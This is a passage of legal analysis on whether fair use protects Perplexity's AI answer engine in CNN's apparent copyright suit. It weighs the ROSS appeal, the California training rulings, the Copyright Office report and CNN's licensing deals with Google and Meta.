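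Neither ruling binds a New York court, and running an answer engine differs from training a model in ways that matter to the fourth factor. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not claim that Anthropic's product gave users copies of their books, and Meta's model could not reproduce more than about 50 words from any of the books in *Kadrey*. CNN's complaint includes examples of long verbatim passages. Perplexity may also fetch the bridge story each time somebody asks about it, for the same reason a reader would open it. CNN can therefore argue that each answer replaces a visit to its site, without needing the dilution theory.

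The rulings still weaken CNN's licensing argument. If Judge Preska found retrieval as transformative as the California judges found training, then under their reasoning she would disregard the Google fee too.

### The ROSS decision

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a defunct legal research company. The court was the first US appeals court to decide a fair use case about AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in court opinions.

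ROSS wanted a search engine that could answer plain-language legal questions with passages from those opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and several passages graded by how well they answered it, and used thousands of headnotes to write the questions. ROSS advertised its product against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called this "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which a company hoped to compete directly by using the material for a very similar purpose.

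The lower court had gone further on licensing, holding in 2025 that harm to a potential market for AI training data "is enough" (quoted in Sag, 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*). Sag, a law professor, criticised the ruling. It is less clear how much the appeals court relied on that market. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) says the fourth factor favoured Thomson Reuters because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) quotes the court as also finding that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI "is rapidly developing".

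If that quotation is accurate, it helps CNN, whose market already has several buyers. But Mills overstates the decision by describing it as a rule that training is never fair where a licensing market exists or is emerging. Courts weigh all four fair use factors, and ROSS also lost on the purpose of its copying. Mills's article also wrongly implies that the Third Circuit affirmed the *Bartz* ruling, which came from another circuit in a case that ended in a settlement.

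ROSS's system was not generative; it returned existing passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, adds that headnotes are less creative than many of the works in other AI cases and that ROSS competed more directly with the copyright owner. Lawyers still expect other courts to test the reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

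Some of these differences favour CNN in a case against an answer engine. ROSS's users never saw a headnote, while Perplexity's users have received CNN's own sentences, in the examples CNN gives. The court also rejected convenience as an excuse, because ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free opinions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," it wrote, in a line Brinsa quotes. Perplexity has a better claim to necessity when CNN is the only outlet reporting something, though it could still ask for a licence. The decision doesn't bind Preska, since New York is in the Second Circuit.

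### The Copyright Office and the New York cases

The U.S. Copyright Office took a position between the two sides in its May 2025 report on generative AI training. It concluded that the fourth factor will weigh against unlicensed use where AI companies can realistically buy licences, but may favour the copier where the obstacles to licensing are too great, because there is then no working market to harm. CNN can cite the Google deal as evidence that an AI company can find it, negotiate with it and reach terms.

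The Office also considered retrieval separately, and thought it less likely to be transformative when the product summarises or abridges works such as news articles than when it supplies links. Much of what Perplexity does is summarise such works, although its answers also contain links. Courts may find the report persuasive but don't have to follow it. A month later, both California judges rejected its view of lost training licences.

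The Cohere ruling did concern retrieval, but it left open whether the copying was fair. The publishers' case against OpenAI, in the same New York court as CNN's, is closer to a decision on fair use. On 2 November 2026 it was awaiting summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on claims covering 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Several of the outside briefs OpenAI cites dispute the market dilution theory. But the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told the court that "robust" markets for AI training licences exist and that the law should recognise harm to them.

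Judge Sidney Stein has that case, so the ruling would not bind Preska. It could still give CNN a recent opinion from the same district on whether contracts like Google's count as evidence of a market. Stein could also reject training licences as such evidence without deciding anything about retrieval.

Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* reports experts' view that publishers suing over training must show either that chatbots use their prose, not merely facts, or that AI is diluting the market for human journalism. A licence fee doesn't show whether the buyer is paying for prose or for facts. If Google pays CNN mainly to learn quickly about events such as a bridge closure, the payment shows that getting facts quickly is valuable, but Perplexity may take those facts for free.

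### Could the failed talks defeat fair use?

Knobbe Martens argues that CNN's failed licensing talks with Perplexity "could doom" a fair use defence, because a judge or jury may think worse of a company that sought a licence and then copied anyway, and because the talks may be evidence that a licensing market exists.

The first reason conflicts with *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew asked to record a parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman", and released it even though the music publisher refused. The Supreme Court wrote that "being denied permission to use a work does not weigh against" fair use, and that the group might have asked simply to avoid a lawsuit. If a refusal did count against fair use, people who asked first would be worse off than those who never asked.

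The Court made that remark about uses that are "otherwise fair", so it doesn't protect Perplexity if the rest of the fair use analysis goes against the company. Failed licence talks didn't decide the outcome in three later cases either. Google failed to agree on a licence for the Java software platform, copied part of it for Android, and won its fair use case in the Supreme Court in 2021. The publisher of the Grateful Dead book also won, after negotiating over the posters without reaching a deal. TVEyes, which said it had approached Fox and been turned away, lost.

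ROSS had also been refused a licence. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* reports Thomson Reuters' argument that obtaining the headnotes through a contractor after that refusal was bad faith. In a footnote that Brinsa describes, the Third Circuit found that good faith, if it still matters, counted against ROSS. The court described conduct beyond a failed negotiation, including an employee posing as a solo lawyer to ask about a Westlaw account. If CNN can prove that Perplexity evaded its blocks, that would therefore be better evidence of bad faith than the talks.

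Knobbe Martens's second reason is stronger. *Campbell* prevents a court from punishing Perplexity for asking, but CNN can still use the outline agreement to show that Perplexity saw a market for CNN's work. In one respect the agreement is better evidence than the Google contract, because it involves the same buyer and one of the products in the lawsuit. But it covered paywalled articles for Comet Plus subscribers, so it is weaker evidence of what Perplexity would have paid to summarise a free article in an ordinary answer. The defence could also argue that Perplexity was buying access to locked pages rather than permission to copy. Because the agreement bears on only one part of one fair use factor, "doom" overstates its likely effect.

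### Does the Google licence match Perplexity's use?

In *Texaco*, the company could have bought a licence for the same photocopying that was in dispute. CNN's contract with Google is less comparable to Perplexity's copying. An article overview previews one CNN story, while Perplexity answers any question from many sources. Google may also be paying for a data feed, goodwill or the right to experiment, none of which shows what a licence for Perplexity's kind of copying would cost. If the contract covers training, that part is even less comparable, because CNN's suit is about retrieval.

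In the Google Books case, the Second Circuit rejected the authors' comparison with paid licences for digital books. Those licences gave readers far more text than Google's snippets did, so they didn't prove a market for snippets. In CNN's case, a similar mismatch could help either side. If Google pays to show a short preview, a company that delivers the whole bridge story has taken something at least as valuable. But Perplexity has taken less than Google bought if it states only that the bridge is closed. CNN's contract with Meta looks like a closer comparison because it covers current news in a chatbot's answers, and Meta confirmed the contract before CNN sued.

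CNN would probably have to reveal more of the Google deal to use it effectively in court. In American civil cases, each side can generally demand documents that are relevant to a claim or defence and not unreasonably burdensome to produce. A confidentiality clause doesn't usually prevent this, though a judge can limit access to the contract to lawyers and expert witnesses and keep the price out of public filings. Google could also ask the court to protect the deal's terms, particularly from Perplexity, which competes with Google in search.

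The terms might help Perplexity. The contract could say that Google doesn't accept it needs a licence, or assign most of the fee to delivery. If the price was low, Perplexity could also cite it if CNN won and the court had to decide how much CNN had lost. CNN could avoid some of this by relying on its other licences, but Perplexity could still ask for the Google contract and argue that CNN had chosen only the comparisons that suited it.
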